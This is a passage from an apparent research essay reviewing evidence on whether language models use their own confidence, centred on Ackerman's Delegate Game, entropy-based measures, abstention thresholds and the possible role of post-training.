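"I don't know" is a familiar reply, and training may have taught models to give it to certain questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a less familiar way of avoiding errors. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions but no request for the model to rate its confidence.

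Ackerman gave the game to models from six developers, using science questions from the GPQA benchmark and factual questions from SimpleQA. If the models use their own confidence, they should delegate the questions they got wrong in an earlier test. Many did so to some extent, even after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. But the highest correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets.

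This weakness comes partly from the measure, since a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's earlier answer distribution, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Confidence may also have changed between the test and the game, since the models changed their answers on almost 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

Models scored worse on the entropy measure in reasoning mode, where their final answers had so little entropy that there was hardly any variation to relate to their decisions. Ackerman notes that such a model could still have had a confidence signal before it settled on an answer. Low entropy at the end of a response therefore makes this kind of test less sensitive, so a weak correlation in a collapsed model would be hard to interpret.

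Surface cues often predicted delegation as accurately as the models' own uncertainty did, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

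Many of the models therefore had at least part of the information they needed but made limited use of it, much as the models in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tasks didn't fully use their abilities. Newer models tended to score higher, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so the result may understate what current models can do.

### A rule would be enough

A rule such as "abstain when confidence is low" would produce the same results as these experiments, though narrowing that happens regardless of the question can't explain them. When the model can abstain freely, the rule produces a threshold. Steering lowers the confidence that the rule acts on, so the model abstains more. When the prompt sets the threshold, the model only has to follow the rule it is given. *Causal Evidence* never varied the penalty for an error, which would have helped distinguish following a rule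 from pursuing a goal.

When researchers have stated the penalty for an error, the results have not supported the idea that models have a goal. In one set of tests from early 2026, several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so large that frequent abstention would have earned the most points. But models may be better at applying a threshold they are given than at working one out from a penalty, so the result doesn't show that they lack the goal.

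The experiments also don't show where the behaviour comes from. All the models in *Causal Evidence* were already instruction-tuned, and the paper doesn't compare versions from before and after RL. It names RLHF only as one possible reason the thresholds differ so much. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and RL may reward signals of caution without tying them closely to correctness, but didn't test this.

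Ackerman's results weakly suggest that training after the text-prediction stage matters. OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer questions themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. The bias varied more by developer than by model size, which suggests a trained habit, though developers' models also differ in architecture and data. To find out whether RL contributes, researchers could repeat the first two phases of *Causal Evidence* on the published checkpoints of an open model such as Tülu 3 or Olmo 3.
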